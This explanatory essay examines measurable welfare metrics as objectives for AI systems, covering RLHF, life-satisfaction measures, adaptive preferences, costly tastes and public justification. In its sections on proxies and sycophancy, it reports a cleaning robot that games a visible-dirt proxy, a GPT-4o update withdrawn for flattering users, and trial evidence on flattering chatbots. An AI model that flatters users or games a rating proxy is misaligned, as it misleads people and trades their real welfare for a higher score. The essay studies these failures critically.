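# Measurable welfare metrics as objectives for AI systems that serve many people

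## What it means to give an AI system a measure of welfare to pursue

A welfare metric is a rule that turns facts about a person's life into a score of how well that person is doing. An AI system that affects many people needs something like this because many of its choices make some people better off and others worse off. The usual metric is subjective satisfaction, which is how well things are going from the person's own point of view, as inferred from ratings, choices, feelings or survey answers. The main alternatives are metrics that an outsider can check, such as resources (what a person holds or has a claim to) and capabilities (what a person is really able to do and be). Philosophers and economists were debating these measures long before anyone considered building them into machines.

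The welfare at issue is that of the system's stakeholders, meaning everyone whose life it affects, whether or not they use it. A pedestrian whom a delivery robot forces off the pavement is a stakeholder, even though she never gets to rate the robot in an app. Some definitions are narrower. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models collective control of an AI system mathematically. In its model, each stakeholder states preferences about the system's output, and the company that runs the system is not a stakeholder. The wider definition suits a discussion of welfare better, because the people a system harms may never get to state a preference about it.

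### How a system comes to have a target

A target, or objective, is the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase. The most direct way to supply one is to write it down. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It reads the room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold, although the designer specified only the reward.

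This works when someone can state in advance what success looks like. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, so developers of language models learn the target from people's judgements. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, as Halpern and Micha describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

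The reward model usually rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer $y$ is worth $u(y)$ to an annotator and answer $y'$ is worth $u(y')$, the chance that she picks $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(y)-u(y'))}}.$$

If two answers have the same score, the annotator is equally likely to pick either, and if one scores 1 higher, she picks it about 73% of the time. Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the values of $u$ from the picks. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to all of a person's scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores can therefore show which answer someone favours, but not how well off she is. They also don't distinguish an annotator who is merely decisive from one who cares a great deal, because the size of a gap comes from how consistently she chooses.

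Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, call hand-written targets top-down and learned ones bottom-up, and find that the designer must make a moral choice with either kind. The designer must decide which principle to write into a top-down target, or whose behaviour to learn a bottom-up target from, and give a reason for choosing those people.

An AI system nearly always ends up increasing a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt because looking under every surface takes too long, so the robot can score well without cleaning properly. Annotators' choices are also a proxy, and a rather distant one for welfare. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful,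 harmless or truthful, rather than what would make their own lives go better. Even asking people about their own enjoyment can mislead. If most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, that is decent evidence that they would enjoy it, but poor evidence about whether the model should do it, all things considered.

### From one person to many

Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, has centred on one system serving one person. If that person prefers option A to option B, the system can give her A, however strong or weak her preference is compared with other people's. Once a second person prefers B, the two rankings alone can't determine what the system should do. Its designers need an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person is better off, or gains more, than another. This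 is easy when the stakes are very unequal, as in Tan and colleagues' example of someone who would rather not wear a mask, where sparing him a small inconvenience leaves another person severely ill. In most cases the stakes are closer, which makes the comparison harder.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows where the comparison enters. Suppose that every person, and the system as well, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory (the standard rules for consistent choice under uncertainty), that all the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then, as Tan and colleagues set out, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

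$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial judge would treat herself as equally likely to be any of the people concerned.

Giving each $U_i$ equal weight does not settle which option is best, because the units of each $U_i$ are arbitrary. Suppose two bus passengers score two possible routes. The first gives the north route 3 and the south route 1, and the second gives them 4 and 5, so north wins by 7 to 6. If we triple the second passenger's scores to 12 and 15, south wins by 16 to 15, even though she makes exactly the same choices as before, both between the routes and between gambles on them. We therefore can't tell from her choices which scale is right. Tan and colleagues conclude that any such comparison between people's scores needs a moral justification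 that utility theory alone cannot provide.

Engineers who combine people's preferences have to put them on a common scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on the features of an outcome, rescales every list to the same overall magnitude, and averages them. The average can then serve as the objective for the policy that allocates hearts. The rescaling is in effect an interpersonal comparison, because it gives someone with a mild opinion the same influence on the average as someone who cares about little else. Giving them equal influence is a moral position, even though it is part of a normalisation step, and one could defend it as a version of one person, one vote.

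Developers who pool everyone's ratings also take a position, usually without writing it down. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained on pooled ratings has the same expected effect on welfare as a lottery that, for each question, draws an annotator at random and answers as that annotator would. The proof assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the questions in training resemble those in use. A person who supplies more of the labels has more weight, and a stakeholder who supplies none has none. When annotators choose without error, the strength of their preferences has no effect either. The paper also proves that such a lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the attainable welfare if a few people care strongly about something that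 a large majority mildly opposes. That pattern did not appear in the four real datasets the paper examined.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes this practice as building a utility function for a "mythical" representative user. It measures the resulting loss as the best average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility that training achieves. A ratio of 2 would mean that training achieves half the best possible average utility.

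Not every collective decision requires comparing people's welfare, since a majority vote finds a winner from rankings alone. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, grants that the old claim that social choice requires such comparisons is refuted on a narrow reading, and defends it only on a broader one. A system that sends help to whoever is worst off does need them, because it must put people on a common scale to identify who that is.

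### Three theories of well-being

What that scale should measure depends at least partly on what well-being is, meaning what is ultimately good for a person rather than useful for getting something else. The standard classification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows, divides theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience's value by its duration and intensity, which implies that an oyster with a faint but steady pleasure would, if it lived long enough, be better off than a human being with eighty fulfilling years. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, though critics doubt that a view with room for nobility still values pleasure alone. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more serious objection. The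 machine would give a person any experiences she liked, such as those of writing a great novel, without her knowing that none of it was real, and Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake. A hedonist can answer that our attachment to reality is a habit of thought that tends to make lives more pleasant. The encyclopedia's entry takes that reply seriously and objects to how quickly hedonism is now commonly dismissed.

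On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. This explains what the experience machine fails to provide, because someone who wants to write a novel wants to actually write it, not just to have the impression of having written it. Other cases have led theorists to revise the theory. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Adding up fulfilled desires would recommend taking it, so some theorists give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. But a monk who has lived a sheltered life since early childhood may want to stay in the monastery only because he cannot picture life as a cook or gardener, so these theorists appeal to what a person would desire with full information. This version still faces John Rawls's example of a brilliant, fully informed mathematician who wants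 above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Others object that desiring something is not what makes it worthwhile, since people want to write novels because they already think it worth doing.

Objective list theories name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better and do not reduce to pleasure or fulfilled desire. Some of these theories explain the list, for instance by holding that every item perfects human nature, while others hold that each item is good in its own way and offer no further explanation. Critics often call these theories élitist because they can count something as good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. A hybrid version weakens this objection by counting a listed good only when the person enjoys or wants it. Another reply is to put autonomy on the list.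 Deciding what belongs on the list ultimately depends on considered judgement, but hedonists and desire theorists rely on such judgement just as much to decide what makes a life better.

### What well-being is and what anyone can measure

These theories only loosely constrain the choice of a metric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a very élitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism. Likewise, a convinced hedonist can want a city to allocate housing by income and health, because officials can verify both, reports of contentment may only reflect low expectations, and people who disagree about the good life may find such a measure easier to accept. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that people have a reason to misreport when they know their answers will steer a system. People can misreport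 income too, but officials can check it against payslips.

It is also coherent to hold an objective theory of welfare and measure welfare through self-reports. For example, someone who regards friendship as an objective good might use a loneliness survey as the best available evidence of who lacks it.

According to the encyclopedia's entry, desire theories of well-being owe their present dominance to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and harder still to weigh between people, and turned to preferences because choices could reveal them. That was a reasonable way to get data, but it does not show that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Tan and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between the rule a system uses to combine people's answers and the standard used to judge the outcome. The answers are information about what people care about, and the best rule is the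 one that produces the best outcome by that standard, given the information available.

### Target, limit or test

A developer who has settled on a metric still has to decide how to use it. If the metric is the target, the system looks for ways to raise it, including ways that nobody foresaw. If the metric is a limit, the system pursues something else but can't choose any option that would push a person's score below a floor. The developer can also keep the metric out of the system, and people can use it as a test afterwards to find out how the stakeholders fared.

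Wojtowicz and colleagues study a system that maximises the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with a floor of $b_n$ on the welfare of each person $n$. Setting $b_n = 0$ means that nobody does worse than if the system had chosen at random. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language-model answers. Without a floor, maximising the sum left some people below zero. The floor removed those losses but reduced average welfare, and the reduction grew as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for that reduction.

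A limit also works like a target that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The solution with floors is the same as that of an ordinary maximisation in which person $n$ has weight $w_n + \eta_n$ instead of $w_n$, where $\eta_n$ is positive only for those people.

A test is most useful when it measures something the training target does not. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on a weighted mix of reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the company tried the model on a small number of users and looked at usage patterns, side-by-side preferences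 and the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The update included several other changes, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. But a trial that relied so heavily on what users liked was poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery.

### Three residents and 12 units of money

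The choice of metric can change whom an AI system helps. In an invented case, a city's AI system has 12 units of money to distribute among three residents, and it helps whoever its metric ranks worst off. Ana needs part of her income for wheelchair equipment and transport. Ben has expensive tastes. Chitra has been poor all her life.

| Resident | Income | Rating of own life (out of 10) | Circumstances |
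|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | Needs 6 units of her income for wheelchair equipment and transport |
| Ben | 20 | 4 | Costly tastes; each 4 units he receives raise his rating by 1 |
| Chitra | 6 | 7 | Poor all her life |

Which of the three is worst off, and who should get the 12 units?

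## Subjective satisfaction and the arguments against it as a target

If the city's system measures welfare by the residents' ratings, Ben is worst off, with a rating of 4. He stays lowest until all 12 units have raised him to 7, level with Chitra, so he gets all the money and ends up with an income of 32. Chitra still has 6, and Ana has 4 left after paying for her equipment and transport.

Critics raise several objections to using subjective satisfaction as a target. People may use rating scales differently, so that one person's 4 means what others mean by 7. Some may be satisfied because they have learned not to expect much. Others may be dissatisfied because of tastes that are their own responsibility. And a system scored on ratings might raise its score more easily by charming people than by helping them. How much each objection matters depends on where the system gets its evidence of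 satisfaction.

### Choices, ratings, feelings and judgements of a life

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result revealed preference. Recommender systems rely on the same idea. As Tan and colleagues describe, many of them show people the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that these are the most rewarding. Because people make mistakes, AI researchers usually add some noise and assume that the chance of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility:

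$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0 the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option more reliably. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options and $\beta = 1$. Choices are weak evidence of what a person wants, because flipping the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability unchanged. The same record of choices therefore fits both a person who pursues what she wants and a person who pursues the opposite. The second person is implausible, but milder cases are common. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may love them, or may be unable to stop.

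When people rate a system's answers, for example with a thumbs-up in a chat window, they do give a verdict, but on the answer rather than on their lives. Reports of momentary feeling record how people feel now, which is roughly what a hedonist would want to add up. Life-satisfaction questions have people judge their lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Momentary feeling and life satisfaction can diverge sharply, as when a new parent awake at four in the morning feels dreadful but still rates her life a 9.

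Small changes in the wording of a survey question matter, including changes to the time frame it covers. The economist Ori Heffetz makes this point about time frames in the *Workshop Summary* (2026) from The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research. A programme that improves someone's week may greatly change her answer about that week but barely change her answer about her whole life.

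### The case for life satisfaction

The most developed subjective metric is the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale, for one person, for one year. Raising one person's life satisfaction from 4 to 7 for a year therefore produces 3 WELLBYs. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* states the utilitarian premises behind adding WELLBYs together, which are that every person counts equally and that every point on the scale is equally valuable. On this view, moving someone from 2 to 3 is worth as much as moving someone else from 8 to 9.

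The British government already uses it. The Treasury issued its guidance on well-being in 2021. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommended converting points into money linearly, at a central value of £13,000 per point per year, which would make Ben's 3 points worth £39,000. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, telling Parliament in June 2026 that the latest Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising projects, reaffirms the importance of considering well-being.

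Defenders of the WELLBY like it partly because people judge their own lives. An official using it can estimate how much hospital beds and neighbourhood friendships each change people's ratings of their own lives, whereas one working from a list of goods must decide how many beds the friendships are worth. Frijters and Krekel (2022) report that the WELLBY approach gives social life and the environment far more weight than traditional cost-benefit analysis does. A single unit also lets a charity compare cash transfers with psychotherapy, but it works less well for comparing better lives with longer ones. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that uses the method, conceded at the Unjournal workshop that he had no solution for that trade-off.

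People who live with a condition also know things about it that outsiders don't. Plant's colleague Samuel Dupret contrasted the WELLBY with the DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of lost health. The DALY's weights come from asking members of the public, most of whom don't have the conditions in question, which of two states is less healthy. According to Dupret, they rate moderate mobility problems as about as bad as mental health problems, but the life satisfaction of people who have these conditions shows that the mental health problems are much worse. In a panel of Europeans, depression was associated with a loss of more than one point of life satisfaction. An official who saw Ana's wheelchair might assume that her life was going badly, but she gives it an 8, and she is in a better position to know.

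The economist Caspar Kaiser listed what has to be true for the WELLBY to work. A change in someone's answer must reflect a change in her life, not in how she uses the scale. Steps on the scale must be equal. Decisions about the length of life need a neutral point, at which living longer is neither good nor bad. And life satisfaction has to be the right thing to measure, which a hedonist may doubt. Kaiser added that measures based on income or health raise much the same concerns, but people worry about them less because those measures are older. He has a point, since an extra pound is worth more to some people than to others.

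### Whether Ben's 4 is lower than Chitra's 7

The oldest objection is that satisfaction can't be compared between people. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no test could make the comparison, because a blood test measures only blood and introspection shows each person only her own mind. If he was right, a system that sends money to the least satisfied person relies on a ranking nobody can verify.

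Surveys may not avoid this problem, even though everyone answers on the same scale. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that researchers usually assume everyone turns feelings into numbers in the same way, and that this amounts to assuming that interpersonal comparisons are possible, which many economists dispute.

Researchers can at least check how differently people use numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is from 0 to 100. People who gave higher numbers to these questions also tended to give higher numbers about their own lives. They describe each person's habits with a shifter, for how high the person's answers run, and a stretcher, for how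 much of the scale the person uses. After they adjusted for these habits and for random error, the variance in measured well-being fell by more than half. A good part of the inequality that a system might set out to reduce therefore came from scale use and random error rather than from differences in well-being.

The same method could help with Ben. Suppose all three residents read a short description of somebody's life and rated how satisfied they would be living it, and Ben's rating was 3 points below the others'. Shifting his answers up by 3 would turn his 4 into a 7, and he would no longer be worst off. Some evidence suggests that such corrections work. Daniel Benjamin reported at the Unjournal workshop that they raised the correlation between people's actual weight and their rating of it from 0.23 to 0.51, and the same correlation for height from 0.49 to 0.60.

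The corrections also have weaknesses. Kaiser observed that everyone probably sees the same circle, but people may not rate circles the way they rate their lives. Descriptions of lives are closer to the real question, but a poor reader and a rich one may fill in the missing details differently. More seriously for the city's system, Benjamin and colleagues found that corrected scores for individuals are biased and noisy when based on only a few calibration questions. They therefore correct averages and other population statistics, but the city has to rank three individuals.

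### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, averaging their answers assumes that every step on it stands for the same difference in satisfaction. Suppose both residents of one street rate their lives 5, and the two residents of another rate theirs 2 and 7. The first street has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the top steps stand for larger differences than the lower ones, so that a 7 should count as 10, the second street's average becomes 6 and the ranking flips, even though the answers and their order are the same.

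Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that researchers can almost never rank groups by happiness without making assumptions about the spacing between points on the scale. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data failed the conditions for such a ranking in every one. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. Lang prefers to look at outcomes such as suicide, longevity and illness (Medical Xpress, 2019).

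*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that the useful question is how close the scales come to equal spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, set out to measure this. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the answers 0 to 10 along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant. If $\Delta$ is the list of gaps between neighbouring answers, their measure of unevenness is

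$$C = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{maxSD}(\Delta)},$$

the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest it could be. Equal gaps give 0, and a scale on which a single gap takes up the whole line gives 1. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17. The sliders started in random positions, which averaged about 0.3, so people's scales were clearly more even than chance but not perfectly even.

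The two economists then reworked more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. A plausible amount of unevenness could reverse the sign of about 25% of them, and about 60% could reverse if any spacing were allowed. Bond and Lang are therefore right that many findings could flip in principle, but most keep their sign under the unevenness that people actually show. The relative sizes of effects were much more fragile. It is fairly safe to conclude that unemployment makes people less satisfied and income makes them more satisfied, but not to say how much income makes up for losing a job.

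This is a problem for using satisfaction as a target. A researcher can find out whether unemployment is bad without knowing how much money would make up for it, but a system that divides a budget between job training and cash grants needs that exchange rate. Correcting for differences in how people use the rating scale can also change the rate. Heffetz reported that the correction could change it by a factor of five, though the coefficients Benjamin presented at the same workshop imply a smaller change.

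How much these differences in ratings distort the system's choices also depends on its rule. If it helps whoever gives the lowest rating, uneven steps on a shared scale don't change whom it helps, because the lowest answer is still the lowest. But a harsh marker like Ben can mislead it badly. If it maximises the total rating, harsh marking matters less, because a constant 3-point shift cancels out when we subtract Ben's rating before he is helped from his rating afterwards. The spacing of the steps then matters a great deal, as does how widely each person spreads their answers.

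So the original objection is too strong, because people's answers carry comparable information and researchers can improve it. But Heffetz, who helped develop the corrections, does not think the metrics are ready for people to delegate decisions to them entirely, and making one of them a system's target involves such delegation.

### Chitra's contentment

Chitra has been poor all her life, yet she rates her life a 7. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the general pattern as a person's assessment of her well-being falling out of line with her objective situation. The philosopher Jon Elster named this pattern after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made it central to their criticism of satisfaction as a measure of well-being. Sen's examples include landless labourers and women in oppressive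 households who take pleasure in small mercies because hoping for more would be unbearable.

The argument starts from the psychological claim that people who are deprived for long enough come to want less. Since satisfaction depends partly on what people want, their satisfaction ratings are then higher than their circumstances would suggest. A system that directs help to people with low ratings will pass them over. The argument's final premise is the moral claim that wanting less does not weaken a person's claim to help.

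The evidence for the psychological claim is mixed. Crettaz (2013) used Swiss survey data from 2006 to 2010 to test whether poor people's answers shift downwards to match their means. Many subjective indicators showed this bias, but general life satisfaction was among the robust ones. *One man's rags are another man's riches*, which also tracked individuals over time, found that people adapted mostly to rising incomes rather than falling ones. Over the longer period, people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than people with steady incomes, while people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied, so they had not fully adjusted to having less.

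These results weaken the claim that people generally get used to losing money, but they don't do much to answer Sen. Chitra has always been poor, so researchers have no rating from a better-off time to compare with her current one. Adaptation to rising incomes is also a problem for a satisfaction target. If Chitra's income doubled and her rating soon returned to 7, training a system on ratings would do little to make it raise the incomes of people like her.

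The critic's argument also depends on what Chitra's 7 means. She may have lowered her standard for a 7, so that she is less satisfied than someone else who gives the same answer. In that case her rating overstates her satisfaction, and calibration questions might reveal this. Or she may be as content as she reports. Then her rating is accurate, and better survey methods won't help the critic, who has to argue that contentment isn't all that matters. A hedonist can reject that and say that a contented poor person really is doing well, whatever else society owes her.

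Defenders can also point to Ana. People who become disabled often find new aims and build lives they value, and it would be insulting to tell them that their satisfaction is a mistake. Anyone who discounts Chitra's 7 as adaptation needs to explain why Ana's 8 should be accepted. One possible test is what each would choose if given the option. Chitra would probably take a higher income, even though she has stopped dwelling on the lack of it. People can be reconciled to having very little and still prefer more, so a metric based on informed preferences may detect a deprivation that a satisfaction rating misses.

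### Ben's costly tastes

In a 1981 article, Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. Once he has it, he is less satisfied than neighbours with the same income. A society committed to equal satisfaction would have to send him money until he caught up. Dworkin thought it unfair to make the neighbours pay for his new taste, and proposed equalising people's resources instead.

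The argument works only if the system sends help to whoever is least satisfied and some people cost more to satisfy than others. Both conditions hold in the city, where Ben gets all the help although he started with the highest income. The argument also depends on the moral premise that people should bear the cost of their own tastes. This is easy to accept in Louis's case because he cultivated his taste on purpose.

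One way to avoid the result is to maximise total satisfaction instead of raising the lowest. Ben gains only one point from 4 units. If Chitra would gain more from them, a system that maximises WELLBYs would help her first, and Ben's costly tastes would become a reason to give him less. But the same rule can work against Ana. If she has to spend much of any money she receives on equipment before it improves anything else, the system may give her less too. Sen raised this objection to utilitarianism in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, and it is at least as troubling as Dworkin's objection to equal satisfaction.

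The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged the moral premise instead. Many people never chose their expensive tastes and can't get rid of them. Someone who has always found tap water revolting, and so has to buy bottled water, seems to have more in common with Ana than with Louis. Cohen would compensate people for this kind of bad luck but not for tastes they could have avoided. Richard Arneson similarly proposed equalising people's opportunities for welfare, so that those who waste a fair opportunity have no further claim.

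These proposals fit many people's sense of fairness better than equal satisfaction does, but a system can't carry them out using ratings alone. Ben's rating of 4 doesn't show whether he chose his tastes, tried to change them or grew up with them. The system would have to investigate his past, and he would have good reason to present his tastes as beyond his control. Dworkin's argument is therefore a strong objection to a rule that raises the lowest rating and considers nothing else, but it doesn't show that satisfaction is irrelevant to what people are owed.

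### When the system changes what it is scored on

So far the city's system has only measured people's satisfaction, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day also shapes it. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily. When the score is a person's own report, changing how she feels about the system or her life may be easier than improving her life. A rise in the score is then not good evidence that she is better off. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which did well on user ratings before its release, fits this pattern, but OpenAI's account did not settle how such a model affects people's lives over time.

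Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot that supported their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. All the chatbots ran on the same model with different instructions. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

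People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). A developer optimizing for session ratings would have chosen the flattering version.

Letting users choose would not have solved the problem. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who picked another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

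The loss in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. They also chose topics on which flattery was especially likely to matter. The flattering chatbot did no better or worse than the others on emotional well-being over the three weeks.

Facts that outsiders can check may miss harms that subjective questions reveal. The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, so a city that monitored its residents' social lives by counting hours would have seen nothing wrong. (The hours were also survey answers, but an accurate log of them would have been no more informative.) Ibrahim and colleagues found the harm by asking people how satisfied they were with their social lives. That question was useful partly because nobody was training the chatbot to raise the answer. This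 suggests that the argument against subjective satisfaction applies mainly to scores that the system is rewarded for increasing, and much less to subjective questions held back as a test.

It is unclear what kind of harm the drop in social satisfaction reflects. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the flattering chatbot the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the drop. Their friends may have been as kind as before but seemed worse in comparison with a chatbot that never disagreed. If so, this is the reverse of Chitra's adaptation, because their standards rose to match an unusually indulgent source of support. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself might then conclude that nothing had been lost yet, but on a hedonist view, or any view that counts satisfaction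 itself, enjoying one's friends less is already a loss.

Over longer periods, the hours people spend with others in person may change as well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up intensive or intimate use reported lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the statistical link. The study was not an experiment, and people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to chatbots. But counting hours would have shown a difference here, unlike in the three-week trial.

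## Public justification: measures that people with different values could accept

Suppose researchers fixed every fault in the residents' ratings and found that Ben really was the least satisfied of the three. Ana and Chitra could still ask why he should therefore get all 12 units. The survey's accuracy wouldn't answer them, because they want a reason for comparing people by satisfaction at all. Public justification means giving reasons for a rule that people with different values could all accept and whose application they could check. It supports comparing people by resources or capabilities, even if satisfaction were easy to measure.

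### Checking a measure and accepting it

The definition has two requirements, and Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, finds both in John Rawls's publicity condition. Citizens must be in a position to know, and also to accept, the influence that major institutions have on their lives. Gabriel applies this condition to AI systems that help decide who gets bail, a loan or public housing. An organisation that deploys such a system in a public role can't justify it by citing private goals. It also has a duty to test the system beforehand and to explain in nontechnical terms how it performs. But an explanation isn't enough, because people can understand a rule and still have no reason to accept it.

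A measure can meet one of these demands and fail the other. If the city scored residents by how often they attended the cathedral, anyone could check the scores, but Muslims and atheists would have no reason to accept them as a measure of how well they were doing. If it scored residents by whether they lived with dignity, hardly anyone would object, but two officials could visit Ana and give her different scores, and she couldn't show which was wrong. Ben's 4 does badly on both demands, because his neighbours can't verify it and, even if it is true, may deny that it gives him a claim on their money. Income is easy to check, but Ana could object that hers overstates what she has left to live on.

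Developers who train language models on written principles have the same trouble as the officials who score dignity. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, because both have to apply abstract principles that are ambiguous and sometimes conflict. Two annotators who disagree about how much priority to give to reducing a patient's anxiety can prefer different answers to the same question, and both can say that they followed the principles. The paper argues that current methods give annotators too much of this discretion and that nobody scrutinises how they use it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. People can therefore agree on the principles and still disagree about which answers are better.

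Philosophers usually take "could accept" in the definition to mean what people could accept if they were willing to live with others on fair terms. They don't require everyone's actual consent, since Ben may reject any rule that costs him money. This test stops selfish people from vetoing everything, but it also lets whoever applies it decide which objections are unreasonable. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justification that someone works out alone and justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. A developer who asks herself what Ana could accept is doing the former, and she may never think of the wheelchair.

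### A monument or a decent diet

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made an early case against comparing people's claims by their preferences. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of those affected, and objective otherwise. He imagined a man who would give up a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The man's willingness to go hungry doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat. The argument runs roughly as follows:

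1. To decide between claims to help, we need a standard for comparing what people stand to gain or lose.
2. On a purely subjective standard, the more strongly someone wants a thing, the stronger his claim to help in getting it.
3. The man wants the monument more than he wants a decent diet.
4. So on a purely subjective standard, he has a stronger claim to help with the monument than to help with food.
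5. But other people have more reason to help him eat than to help him build.
6. So the right standard is not purely subjective.

Step 3 compares two wants of the same man, so Robbins's doubts about comparing one person's satisfaction with another's don't undermine the argument. The subjective standard would fail even with a perfect measure of desire.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which a desire theorist can dispute. If bread and stone cost the same and the man would rather have stone, giving him bread leaves him worse off by his own standards and looks paternalistic. One way to meet this objection is to give him an ordinary share of money and let him spend it on stone. His neighbours then owe him that share because everyone needs things like food, but the expense of his project doesn't entitle him to a larger one.

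Critics of satisfaction often rely on a stronger premise, that the strength of a desire gives no claim on others. The monument case shows only that strength of desire can't be the whole standard, and in everyday life it often seems to count for something. If two people ask for the last ticket to a concert and one of them has looked forward to it for months, most of us would give it to her. When two patients want the only dose of a painkiller, a doctor may reasonably favour the one who is begging for it, although the desire may just be evidence of worse pain.

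It also matters who is being asked to help. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon, 1996) suggests that friends or relatives may have reason to help someone become an artist even if the career leaves her worse off overall. A friend might likewise haul stone for the monument. The premise is most plausible for strangers and public bodies, who would have to pay for aims they don't share. That is enough for the city's system, which spends everyone's money, but the premise doesn't apply well to a personal AI assistant, whose job is largely to help its user do what she has decided to do.

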